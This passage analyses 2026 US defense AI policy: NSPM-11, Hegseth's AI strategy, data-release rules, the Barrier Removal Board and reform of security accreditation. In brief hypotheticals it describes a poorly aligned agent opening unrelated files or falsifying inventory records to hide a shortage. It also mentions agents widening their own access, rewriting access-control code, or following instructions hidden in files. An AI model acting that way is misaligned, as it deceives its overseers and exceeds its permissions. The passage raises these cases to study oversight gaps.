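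Some of these bans, such as the one on unlawful discrimination, only repeated existing law. Others were policy choices, such as the warning on AI-only intelligence reports, and these lost their presidential backing when NSPM-11 rescinded the framework. The new memorandum's list is much shorter. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

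Other policies may preserve some of the old limits. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that department policy keeps a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions". NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules, in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), require risk management for high-impact AI. How much of the old framework survives therefore depends heavily on the new policy, which did not exist when Trump rescinded the framework.

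Removing the nine bans matters more for what agencies do with AI's output than for security gating, because none of the bans dealt with which files an AI agent may open. The greater loss for security gating was the framework's twelve practices for high-impact AI, which included evaluation by someone outside the development team.

### Deadlines and delivery

The 90-day orders in NSPM-11 were due on September 3, 2026. They covered the new governance policy, the classified annex, a plan for access to computing power, and an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 120-day orders, including those on exchanges, procurement, security practices and testing methods, were due on October 3.

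As of December 2026, none of these deliveries is confirmed. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the weapons directive had not been updated by late July, but the department then had nearly six weeks left. Agencies could have met several of the other deadlines without announcing it, because the annex is classified, the security practices and testing methods go to the White House first, and agencies only have to "initiate" the exchanges. These terms also make it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the safeguards are keeping up with the sharing.

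### The case for NSPM-11 and its critics

In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet from the day of the signing, the White House argued that better AI would protect troops and allow more precise operations with less harm to civilians, and that demand for it inside the government was surging. The White House also criticized NSM-25 as outdated, saying it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

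In NSM-25, the White House told agencies to avoid depending on one company. It asked for simpler procurement so that inexperienced companies could compete, and for access to "a wide range of AI systems". The text therefore does not support the charge about suppliers, although agencies may still have ended up dependent on one company.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, assessed NSPM-11 largely favorably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen argued that the government depends on technology it does not own and cannot replicate, and that the memorandum is an attempt to manage that dependence. In Nguyen's reading, it treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Nguyen also argued that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wanted Congress to write the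 main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation.

Nguyen also contrasted Biden's reliance on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. The contrast holds for tests of new models before their public release, but NSM-25 had already left the agency concerned to evaluate AI that the government itself meant to use in national security. The order for standard methods is new, and would make it harder for each agency to set its own requirements.

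In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for an advocacy group, Giovanni Rocco also welcomed the memorandum, particularly its call for updated policies and more technical staff.

The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 promised to respect constitutional rights but gave agencies little information on how to do so. The old framework had listed prohibited uses and minimum practices, which the new memorandum did not replace. EPIC also noted that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens.

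EPIC was right about the gap on the day of the signing, when the new governance policy meant to fill it had only been ordered. The concern about citizenship is legally weaker, since NSPM-11 separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution and a memorandum cannot remove constitutional rights. The wording could still mislead an official who relies on it to decide whose data needs protection. Nguyen's defense depends on testing methods and security practices that agencies had not yet written.

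### The shift in autumn 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These additions to the companies' own controls could make a model safer before it reaches the Pentagon, but they do not determine what information the model may read there.

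Trump's own language also softened, though he still judged safeguards by their effect on competition with China. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that about two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

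## The War Department's AI strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, five months before Trump signed NSPM-11, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It is more specific than the presidential directives about who must do what and by when. Hegseth presented it three days later in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. The official transcript, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, includes threats and promises that are not in the memorandum.

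Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted the strategy as the Pentagon's third on AI in four years and noted that the 2023 version, under Biden, also emphasized rapid adoption of commercial models. Hegseth added stronger means of enforcement. He set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. One, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel, and two others develop AI agents. He also ordered "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts and gave officials new ways to obtain data, speed up approvals and set rules aside.

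### The ranking of risks

Hegseth told the department to adopt his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system does what its developers and users intend. A poorly aligned agent asked to fix a shortage of spare parts might open unrelated files, or change the inventory records so that they no longer showed the shortage.

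He didn't define the word, and he may have meant something more bureaucratic, such as agreement among all the offices with a stake in a decision. In the speech, his version of the ranking immediately follows a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

On either reading, the sentence gives officials a rule to follow when they are in doubt. An authorizing official normally weighs each system's risk against its value, and the result can differ between systems. Hegseth settled the comparison in advance for all of them. That probably does little harm for a tool that fills in travel forms, but the risk is greater for an agent that can search a Secret network. The memorandum includes no exception for high-risk systems and no example of harm from delaying a system.

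Hegseth applied the same thinking to security, listing authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war", and to do the same with "equities". In government usage, equities are an office's interests in a decision or a piece of information, such as an intelligence agency's interest in protecting a source. The military had made a wartime tradeoff of this kind when it let units in Iraq keep burning CDs on the Secret network.

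The secretary's decision to rank speed first did not by itself repeal any rules. The 2022 instruction on authorization still required a named government official to accept each system's risk, so an official who approved a dangerous system because of the ranking would still be on record as having accepted that risk.

### The data-release rule

In the memorandum's most important change to data access, Hegseth authorized the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's central AI programs, to "direct release of any DoW data to cleared users with valid purpose". The release must be "consistent with security guidelines".

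He also made it harder to refuse CDAO data requests. Anyone who denies one must justify the denial within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who must then "remediate or escalate" the matter to the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg. The rule took effect immediately.

The holder of the data now has to persuade a senior official that it should not be released, whereas previously the person who wanted the data had to persuade the holder. The CDAO can also order a release over the holder's objection.

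Michael is not neutral in these disputes because he supervises the people whose requests he rules on. The department moved the CDAO into his office in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The under secretary for intelligence and security has no stated role in the appeal. Hegseth instead told that official to make sure intelligence data received "parallel treatment".

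There is a good argument for the rule. The 9/11 Commission had complained that agency staff faced no consequences for withholding information, and the seven-day deadline introduced one. Milder orders had not worked well. A May 2021 department memorandum required every component to list its data in shared catalogs, but in January 2026 Hegseth again ordered components to deliver the catalogs, this time within 30 days. In the speech, he complained that too much data was "stranded" in databases built for single programs, where operators and engineers could not see it.

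The speech also attached much harsher consequences to refusal. Hegseth said that the deputy secretary would resolve persistent barriers to data access and could reassign or fire staff or withhold funds "within the statutory limits". He added that "data hoarding" was now a national security risk. The memorandum contains no such penalties, but the people who received it almost certainly knew about them.

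This largely replaces the old incentive to refuse requests with an incentive to grant them. A data holder who refuses has to defend the decision to an under secretary within a week and may fear for their job, while one who releases too much faces only the ordinary rules on mishandling information, which tend to matter after a leak. Holders will drop weak objections, which is the rule's purpose, but they may also drop good objections that are hard to explain, such as when two harmless datasets would expose an intelligence source if combined.

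The phrase "consistent with security guidelines" limits these provisions, but how much is unclear because Hegseth did not list the guidelines or name anyone to judge whether a release is consistent with them. "Valid purpose" also sounds easier to satisfy than need to know, since an analyst can have a valid purpose without needing every record in a database. But an executive order requires need to know for classified data, and Hegseth cannot relax it, so the CDAO must still apply the stricter test to that data.

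The executive order does not name an official to apply that test, so the CDAO could plausibly claim the role. However, someone there who has never seen the data may not count as "an authorized holder" under the 1995 order on access.

### A request under the old and new procedures

Suppose a CDAO team wants to build an agent that predicts which Army helicopters will soon need parts. The best data is in a maintenance database that an Army program office runs on SIPRNet, the Secret-level network. The records show what broke and when, and also which units have too few working aircraft to fly a mission.

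Under the old procedure, the team first has to learn that the database exists, perhaps from a former colleague. It then writes to the program office, which checks the team's clearances, asks what the data is for and decides whether the team needs it. The office worries about the unit names, so it refuses, offers only the fault codes or puts off answering. The team can ask its superiors to raise the matter with the Army, but the Army has no deadline. The program office loses nothing by delaying, even if helicopters stay grounded as a result.

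Under the new procedure, the team finds the database in the Army's catalog and the CDAO requests all of it. If the program office refuses, it has seven days to explain its refusal to Michael, who can resolve the dispute himself or refer it to Feinberg. The CDAO can also skip the request and order the release.

The program office can still argue for sharing the fault codes without the unit names, and a sensible reviewer would probably agree, because the agent doesn't need the names to predict failures. But the memorandum does not tell the CDAO to request only the data it needs. The release now stays narrow only if a program office is willing to object to a powerful requester and can do so quickly.

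The program office could still resist. The seven-day deadline applies to denials, and the memorandum sets no deadline for answering a request, so the office could stay silent until someone treated the silence as a refusal. Hegseth also did not order holders to hand over disputed data while Michael considers the dispute. Even with the data, the team would need security approvals for the system itself before running the agent, unless another part of the strategy removed that requirement.

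### Whether the rule covers AI agents

The data-release rule covers "cleared users", a term the memorandum does not define. An AI agent cannot hold a clearance or sign the nondisclosure agreement that Executive Order 13526 requires, so the rule, read literally, releases data only to people.

The department expects agents to use its data. Hegseth's stated aim was to unlock data "for AI exploitation". On the same day, the department issued a memorandum on Advana, its largest data platform, now called the War Data Platform. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the memorandum calls for standardized, secure data access for "agentic AI and other applications" across the department. This implies that agents will use the platform to read whatever data someone has approved for them. It does not establish that an agent may read everything its user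 may, and the strategy's other published documents come no closer to answering that question.

If the helicopter agent works through an analyst's login, the CDAO in effect releases records to the agent when it releases them to the analyst. The analyst's purpose was to predict parts shortages, but the agent can use the same records to answer any other question for as long as the analyst's access lasts. An agent with its own account could be easier to hold to the original purpose, since administrators could close the account when the project ended.

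Shared agents make "valid purpose" even harder to apply. If an agent answers questions for 500 people, each of them may have a good reason to see only some of the data. Someone would have to check the purpose of every question, not just check once when the CDAO released the database, and the memorandum does not require this.

### Cross-domain access and reciprocity

Hegseth told the CDAO and the department's chief information officer to use their existing authority to speed up "cross-domain data access". The helicopter agent might need parts catalogs from an unclassified network as well as the Secret maintenance records. Copying the catalogs up to the Secret network discloses no secrets, but a file could carry hidden instructions for the agent. Sending the agent's parts orders back down to the unclassified network is riskier, because an order for forty rotor blades could reveal that a unit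 cannot fly. A gateway that checks for classification markings would not catch this if the agent wrote the order without them.

The memorandum does not permit anyone to bypass the approved gateways. The NSA's role in testing them now rests on a presidential memorandum that Hegseth cannot change, but he could speed up the department's own decisions about which connections to allow.

The same passage calls for rapid ATO reciprocity "on behalf of pace-pushing leaders across the Department". Officials had good reason to push for this, because CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that reciprocity had fallen short of its intended use and remained an obstacle to spreading software across the military services. The department had also begun wider reforms of accreditation in 2025.

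Hegseth's sentence lacks the exception for serious cybersecurity risks that Kathleen Hicks made in 2024, although the existing instruction stayed in force. It also ties faster treatment to a leader's urgency rather than to how well the first assessment fits the new use. For example, an assessment of a model used as a chatbot to summarize unclassified supply documents does not cover the same model used as an agent that can edit a Secret database.

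### New models within 30 days

Hegseth wanted the department to have the latest models rather than ones "months or years old". He directed the CDAO to arrange a schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

The strategy requires a schedule that makes it possible to deploy new models within 30 days of release. Commentators have often described this as a requirement to adopt every new model within a month. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote that the strategy "required adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release". The actual requirement is a little weaker, because the CDAO could meet it and still hold back a model that failed its tests. But the department also uses 30-day deployment as one of its criteria for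 buying models, so both companies and officials have a reason to treat the 30 days as a deadline.

Kirkland (2026) reported in *Professor* that Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, called the pace extraordinary for a department that had spent years building testing frameworks. She expected contractors to face heavy pressure to shorten their timelines and wondered which requirements for testing, documentation and certification would remain.

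Quick updates can also improve security, since a new model may resist an attack that fooled the old one. Kane and Chaudhry thought the Pentagon should have removed many of these barriers long ago, but they argued that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out how it fails.

They also wrote that the reliability of leading models varies enormously by task, and cited a benchmark on which models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model. The benchmark dates from 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the models the Pentagon is buying now. Variation between tasks and between models is still a reason to test each new model on the work it will do, and a company could help by giving the department access before public release.

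The department has been much slower than Hegseth promised. In his January speech, he announced that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month". In May, a senior CDAO official told Federal News Network that more models would arrive within a few months. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the platform on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Both had cleared IL5, the level for sensitive unclassified data.

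*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's approval followed "months of security testing". So the strategy did not stop the department from testing a model for much longer than 30 days, at least when it first added that company's product to the platform. The rule may be more likely to shorten testing for updates to a model that is already there, because officials may see less reason to repeat the work.

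### Monthly speed metrics

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time" for the seven pace-setting projects. These measures are a focus of the monthly reports to Feinberg and Michael. The CDAO also ranks a larger group of AI projects "by speed and impact". Funding decisions depend mainly on separate measures of usage and effect on the mission.

None of the metrics in the memorandum covers security, so a project leader who spends three extra weeks limiting an agent's access will look slower in that month's report without scoring better on anything else. The metrics may weaken safeguards more reliably than the waivers do, because a leader under pressure can cut a test short or ask for broader access than the project needs without anyone waiving a rule. A count of overdue security fixes, or of agents with more access than they use, would have given leaders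 some reason to spend time on security.

The speed metrics fit a philosophy of learning from failure, which Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, described in a talk in March. GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* quoted his account of how his office responds to users: "They tell us what's wrong with it, we fix it, we deploy." This works well for faults that users notice, such as a confusing screen or a wrong forecast, but badly for leaks. Users may not notice that an agent has exposed a file, and fixing the agent does not make the file secret again.

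Some projects have been slow despite the pressure. Hegseth wanted initial demonstrations within six months, by early July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which would meet every month, could waive "non-statutory requirements" and would send other obstacles up the chain for a quick decision. In the speech, he called it a "SWAT team" and complained of committees that "coordinated but never decided". Such a board could be very useful for removing rules that remain in place only because nobody has the authority to drop them.

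"Non-statutory" is a broad word. Taken literally, it includes executive orders and presidential memoranda, because Congress did not pass them. But Hegseth could not give the board a power that he did not have himself, and a secretary cannot waive a president's order. The board's real reach is therefore roughly the department's own policy. Applied to the main controls on an AI agent, the limits look like this:

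| Control | Where it comes from | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Department instruction that carries out a federal security statute | The steps and signatures, but not the statutory duty to protect the system |
| Independence of the security assessor | Department instruction | Yes |
| Cloud impact levels | Department policy | Yes |
| Human approval of AI-written changes to critical software | Department instruction | Yes |
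| Least privilege and logs | Department policy, plus a presidential memorandum for national security systems | Only on other systems |
| NSA testing of cross-domain products | Presidential memorandum | No |
| Need to know | Executive order | No |
| Special access programs | Statute and executive order | No |

The board has power mostly over the controls that establish whether a system is safe to run, and less over the rules on who may read classified information. The data-release rule puts more pressure on those access rules than the board does, because it keeps the need-to-know requirement but lets a different official judge whether it is met.

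The board could waive much of the required testing of AI models, because the department's own instructions require it. But the board cannot waive duties that Congress imposed, and Congress also legislated on the subject in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. LawAI, a legal research organization, lists among the act's notable provisions a framework for assessing AI models and physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems. If the act leaves the details to the department, the board may have more room to waive a particular test, because officials could argue that the department chose it and Congress did not require it.

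Human control of weapons is less firmly protected. An opinion article in DefenseScoop (2026) pointed out that US policy relies largely on Pentagon guidance about "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than limits set by Congress. Defense One noted that the strategy did not explicitly rescind the department's preference for meaningful human control, but warned that commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. The 2026 act does, however, include a provision on waivers of the autonomous weapons policy.

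No waiver by the board is publicly known as of December 2026. Kane and Chaudhry credited the board with starting the Pentagon's effort to speed up adoption, and wrote that the department had removed non-statutory barriers over the previous 18 months. Most of that period preceded the board, so other orders must account for some of the change. The board may have waived important security requirements, or it may have dealt mainly with hiring and contracts.

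The memorandum does not require the board to give written reasons for its waivers, set end dates for them or publish how many it has granted. Tillipman noted that the memorandum also mentions no compensating controls, which are substitute safeguards such as closer monitoring of a system exempted from a test. Biden's framework, which Trump later rescinded, required written findings, time limits and a published annual count for its waivers.

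### Using AI to classify information

The data-release rule works within a document's existing classification, but an experiment the department began in October 2026 could change the classification itself. Lawrence reported that on October 5 Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. Feinberg's memo called for an "initial small-scale deployment" within six months. On November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout had started.

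Feinberg argues that bad classification slows innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes". An official who marks a routine document Secret keeps it from everyone who works on unclassified systems, including their AI tools. An Air Force notice in August is evidence of a real problem. It described outdated guidance, high error rates and frequent over-classification by hundreds of officials who used old software, and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

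If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which classify information for the first time. Specially designated officials have always made these decisions. The phrase could mean that AI will make them in future, or only that officials will use AI to help record them all in one place. The memo's description of ACME as "artificial intelligence-aided tools" fits the second reading better. The department did not immediately answer Lawrence's questions about which models it would use or whether it had concerns about using AI on sensitive information.

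Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that the memo was right about over-classification and stovepipes. He thought automation could reduce the mistakes people make when they under-protect some information and over-protect other information, and could get information to allies faster. He expected that most of the information would not be sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

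Wallin worried about the rest. An AI system could misclassify information faster than people do, and people might not catch the error before the information reached someone who should not have it. An adversary might then get it from an ally with poor cybersecurity. Declassifying many documents quickly could let an adversary piece together a secret that no single document contains. He also questioned the pilot's short length.

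The argument about trapped data covers only part of what ACME would have to do well. Correcting an over-classified document frees data without weakening security, but an accurate system would also find documents that need more protection and make them harder to access. If the Air Force judges the pilot by how much data it frees, the system could look successful while missing many under-protected documents.

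When an official marks one report too low, the damage is usually limited to that report and whatever people copy from it. But an AI system that misunderstands a marking rule may make the same mistake on every document the rule covers. Gateways that rely on markings would then let those documents through to a lower network, where an agent could read them without breaking any access rule.

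## Reforms to speed up security accreditation

Hegseth listed authorizations to operate among the department's "blockers", repeating a complaint that security specialists had made for more than a decade. They also argued that the process left systems insecure. If they are right, the department could drop some of its procedures without losing much protection.

### How long authorization takes

There is no official figure for how long an authorization usually takes. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief for CSET, searched public and internal government records for one, or for the usual length of any stage, and found nothing. People also measure from different starting points. A program manager counts from the award of the contract, an authorizing official from the arrival of a complete package, and a contractor from the day someone explains the requirements.

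The available estimates suggest that getting an ATO is slow. FedTech (2025) cited a playbook from a working group at the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center, which estimated that a first ATO takes between six months and three years and that delays sometimes cost more than $1.5 million per system. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 federal projects, in which the process took up to 36 months and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to a web portal. An Agriculture Department official told MeriTalk that the federal average was 210 days, and that the department had cut some approvals to two months.

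These figures all suggest that a first approval often takes more than six months, far longer than the 30 days Hegseth wanted for new AI models. But none of them measures defense systems in general. The working group promotes continuous authorization, the survey figure is a maximum, and the 210 days is a government-wide average.

Much of the delay comes before anyone examines the system's security. A company first has to find an official with authority over its kind of system, and there is no central directory of these officials. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year. The company must then work out what the official wants. NIST's catalogue has over 1,000 controls, officials rarely write down which ones matter most to them, and some offices restrict access to their blank forms.

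The search can also weaken security, because programs that go "authorizing official shopping" have a reason to choose the official who asks for the least paperwork and judges risk most leniently. Carroll recommends publishing a list of officials' areas of authority and their most important controls. The list would save time without removing a check and make the requirements harder to bargain over.

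### Why officials repeat assessments

Some repeated authorization is justified. An authorization covers the software together with its users, data and mission, so a new use normally needs a new authorization. A system that handles the most sensitive intelligence also needs authorization from an intelligence official, because the department has no authority over that data.

Officials also repeat work on systems that are almost the same. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different forms and methods. In a hypothetical example from Carroll, the Air Force approves a drone program that an Army unit wants to use in much the same way. The Army's official struggles with the Air Force's format, cares about different controls and rejects the program. Troops need the drones before anyone can settle the dispute, so the program manager builds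 a second authorization package from scratch.

Authorizing officials have little reason to behave differently. They answer for a breach but not for a delay, so asking for another document is always safer for them. Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026) partly defended them in *The ATO Bottleneck*, arguing that delays are rarely one party's fault and that vendors and program managers often arrive unprepared. Letteer is a former Marine Corps authorizing official and may be inclined to defend the role, but Carroll also found that programs sometimes submit incomplete packages.

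### Why an approval goes out of date

An authorization describes a system as it was on the day of the assessment. Suppose an assessor examines an AI agent in March and an official signs the authorization in June. By July, researchers may have found a flaw in one of the agent's software libraries, and an administrator may have connected the agent to another database. The authorization can remain valid for up to three years despite such changes.

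Programs are supposed to go back to the official after a "significant" change, but the rules do not define the word precisely. A team with an urgent security patch can install it and hope the official agrees that the change was minor, or it can wait months while the flaw stays open. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that long authorizations make it harder for the company to put more secure designs on its classified clouds.

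Carroll also quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". This is one person's account, with too little detail to check, but the mechanism is plausible because a process that delays every change also delays fixes.

Assessments range from physical audits to approval over the phone. Some assessors ask for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud system, and few have the expertise to examine an AI model, so a system with complete paperwork can still have serious weaknesses. These problems are a strong reason to change the process but a weaker reason to skip the initial assessment, which still gives assessors a chance to find a problem before the system handles real data.

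### Software Fast Track

In April 2025, Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of the department's chief information officer, ordered the development of the Software Fast Track initiative in a short memo, *Accelerating Secure Software*. She criticized "lengthy, outdated" authorization processes and acknowledged that the department could not see where much of its software code came from. She gave officials 90 days to write a plan.

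Slides from Carpenter (2025), in *Software Fast Track Initiative*, set out the intended sequence:

1. The department publishes its requirements, so that suppliers know how it will assess them.
2. The supplier submits a package of evidence about its software.
3. An outside assessor reviews the package.
4. The department decides whether to approve the software.
5. Automated tools monitor it afterwards.

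The evidence includes a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. DevX reported that Arrington wanted one list from the vendor and another from the assessor, with AI checking for differences between them. The assessor would also rate the vendor on 12 risk factors, from cybersecurity to financial health. *Pentagon Opening the Throttle on New Rules for Software*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the process could take months and that Arrington aimed to cut it to days or even hours.

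Software Fast Track moves much of the checking to vendors and outside assessors but keeps the decision with the government. It also adds a check, because the component lists would let officials look up which systems contain a common library when someone discovers a flaw in it, which the department previously lacked the information to do. The quality of the checking depends heavily on the assessors, who will have a reason to be lenient if vendors choose and pay them. Arrington's memo did not settle who would choose and pay the assessors.

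Component lists are less useful for AI agents. A list of the model and its surrounding libraries does not show whether the model follows instructions hidden in a document or which folders an administrator has given it access to, so someone still has to test the agent in the environment where it will be used.

The initiative has also run into practical problems. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reported that companies thought the volume of component data would be unmanageable without automation, and that older programs, some with code from the 1990s, struggled to meet the verification standards. The department was looking at a central clearinghouse for the component lists. No published evidence shows that the department has reached Arrington's target of days or hours.

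### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The new framework of September 2025 is a broader reform. In its announcement, the Department of War blamed the old framework's "static checklists and manual processes" for leaving defense systems vulnerable as well as for slowing delivery. The new one has five phases:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Design | Engineers build security into the system's architecture |
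| Build | They implement the design as the system reaches its first usable version |
| Test | Teams validate and stress-test the system before it becomes fully operational |
| Onboard | Automated monitoring starts when the system goes into use |
| Operations | Dashboards and alerts show threats as they appear |

On paper, most of these reforms keep the same checks but run them earlier or more often. A team that gives an agent narrow permissions from the start doesn't have to remove access later, when people already depend on it. The framework also promotes shared services. According to Carroll, an application designed for one of the department's pre-approved platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of its required controls, so assessors can concentrate on the rest.

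The framework could remove checks by emphasizing "critical controls", the ones that matter most to cybersecurity. This focus is sensible because several hundred controls apply to a typical military system and assessors have only a week or two. But it is unclear from the announcement whether the remaining controls become optional, and in August 2026 Carroll was still urging the department to publish the critical controls. If the critical controls cover encryption and passwords but not the permissions of AI agents, an agent could pass assessment with far more access than it needs.

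Carroll judged the framework too new to assess. It seems to suit cloud applications best, and it may not help much with a company's first authorization or with AI that runs on drones and other field equipment.

### Continuous authorization

Continuous authorization is the most developed remedy for outdated approvals. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began using it in 2018. The authorizing official approves how a team builds and monitors its software instead of approving each version. When a developer changes the code, automated tests check for known flaws and broken security settings. If the change passes, it can go live without another signature.

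The department set criteria for this in 2024. A team must continuously monitor its security controls, actively defend the system against attack, and build security work and testing into everyday development. It also needs an official who understands the monitoring data well enough to intervene. That is difficult when one official with few staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems.

Monitoring has long been the weak point. It became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll found that programs rarely achieve it. Some lack money or automation, and others resist giving security teams administrative access to software those teams do not understand, because a mistake could cause an outage.

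Continuous authorization, done properly, performs the same check much faster and more often. But if an official grants it to a system that no one actually monitors, the department gives up the periodic review without replacing it.

AI agents complicate this because their risks can change without a new version of the code. An administrator might connect an agent to a personnel database, or a supplier might update the model behind it. Tests that run only when a developer changes the code would miss both. The official would also need to retest the agent whenever it gets a new data connection or a new model.

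Continuous authorization also does little to speed up the first approval. Carroll found that nearly every claim of an "ATO in a day" came from a program that had already built the automation and knew its authorizing official. The CDAO has its own fast route, and its *Operation Vulcan Logic* page cites lessons from "over 2,000 successful implementations". That figure measures experience but doesn't show how much time the route saved or how secure the systems were.

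### Approval before a contract

In October 2026, the Army extended automation to companies that do not yet have a contract. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) described a service in which companies submit their code to an isolated environment, where AI tools scan it. The Army wants the code assessed and accredited in minutes instead of months. A program manager who later buys the software would get code that the Army had already vetted.

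Officials said they were not lowering the security requirements. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, argued that the service would improve security, because the Army had previously done "weird janky things" to bring in new software and he could not be sure how code was arriving. Bringing software in through one monitored route is clearly better than using an unknown number of unmonitored routes.

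But a scan that takes minutes cannot replace everything in an authorization, because before there is a contract, nobody knows exactly which network the software will run on, what data it will hold or who will use it. If program managers treat the green check mark as full approval, the Army will have skipped the part of the assessment that depends on those facts. The project was due to start on October 23, and the Army has not published results.

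Carroll says the Defense Innovation Board once recommended skipping all compliance work before authorization, but rejects the idea because financial penalties cannot undo the exposure of sensitive data. Carroll would instead have the whole department accept one service's authorization for defined classes of systems that meet published standards, and use AI to attack those systems continuously to find weaknesses. High-risk systems, such as nuclear command and control, would be excluded. This would eliminate repeat assessments, but it would carry the usual risk of reciprocity on a larger scale.

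### The Accelerated Mission Software instruction

The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) adds several controls despite its name. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on August 31. It requires human approval of critical AI-written changes. It also requires machine-readable evidence of what every piece of software on the department's networks contains, how its developers built it and how secure it is.

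AI coding tools face stricter conditions. They need formal cybersecurity approval, their suppliers must promise not to train outside models on government data or prompts, and designated officials must be able to audit use of the tools. Developers must also put AI-written code through the same reviews as human-written code, or similar ones.

Some evidence suggests that these reviews catch a lot. An official at a Navy weapons center in Dahlgren, Virginia, said that its teams reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before production, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. The figure suggests that developers there are reading what the AI writes, which becomes harder as the volume grows, but it does not distinguish dangerous code from code that was merely clumsy or unnecessary.

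The approval rule also gives some protection against agents that expand their own access. If a coding agent rewrites the code that decides who may open a file, a person must approve the change because it alters a security-critical function. The rule does not clearly cover an administrator giving the agent wider permissions through an ordinary settings page.

The same instruction speeds up approvals. It tells the department to test continuously rather than as a final step, and authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". This removes duplicate assessments and gives officials less freedom to require another one. Davies kept one important safeguard, the requirement that development teams arrange periodic cyber tests by independent government testers.

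The controls do not apply to software developed with research or prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. An agent that troops try out in an exercise could count as either a prototype or software in operational use. Components can also request exceptions, and the instruction itself sets no conditions for granting them. The Barrier Removal Board may offer another way around the controls.

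### Central authority under NSPM-12

Trump issued NSPM-12, the memorandum on national security systems, in mid-June 2026, a week after NSPM-11 (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). It mostly tightens control over these systems. Every agency that owns one must obey the directives of the Committee on National Security Systems. In response to a serious threat, the NSA's director can also issue an emergency directive telling an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system, which could presumably include disconnecting an AI agent.

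Under the White House memorandum, the NSA director's role in setting cross-domain requirements also covers keeping classification levels apart on a single system. This matters for AI because one model might serve people with different clearances. If the model keeps a Top Secret document in its memory while answering a user with a Secret clearance, information could cross the boundary without passing through a gateway.

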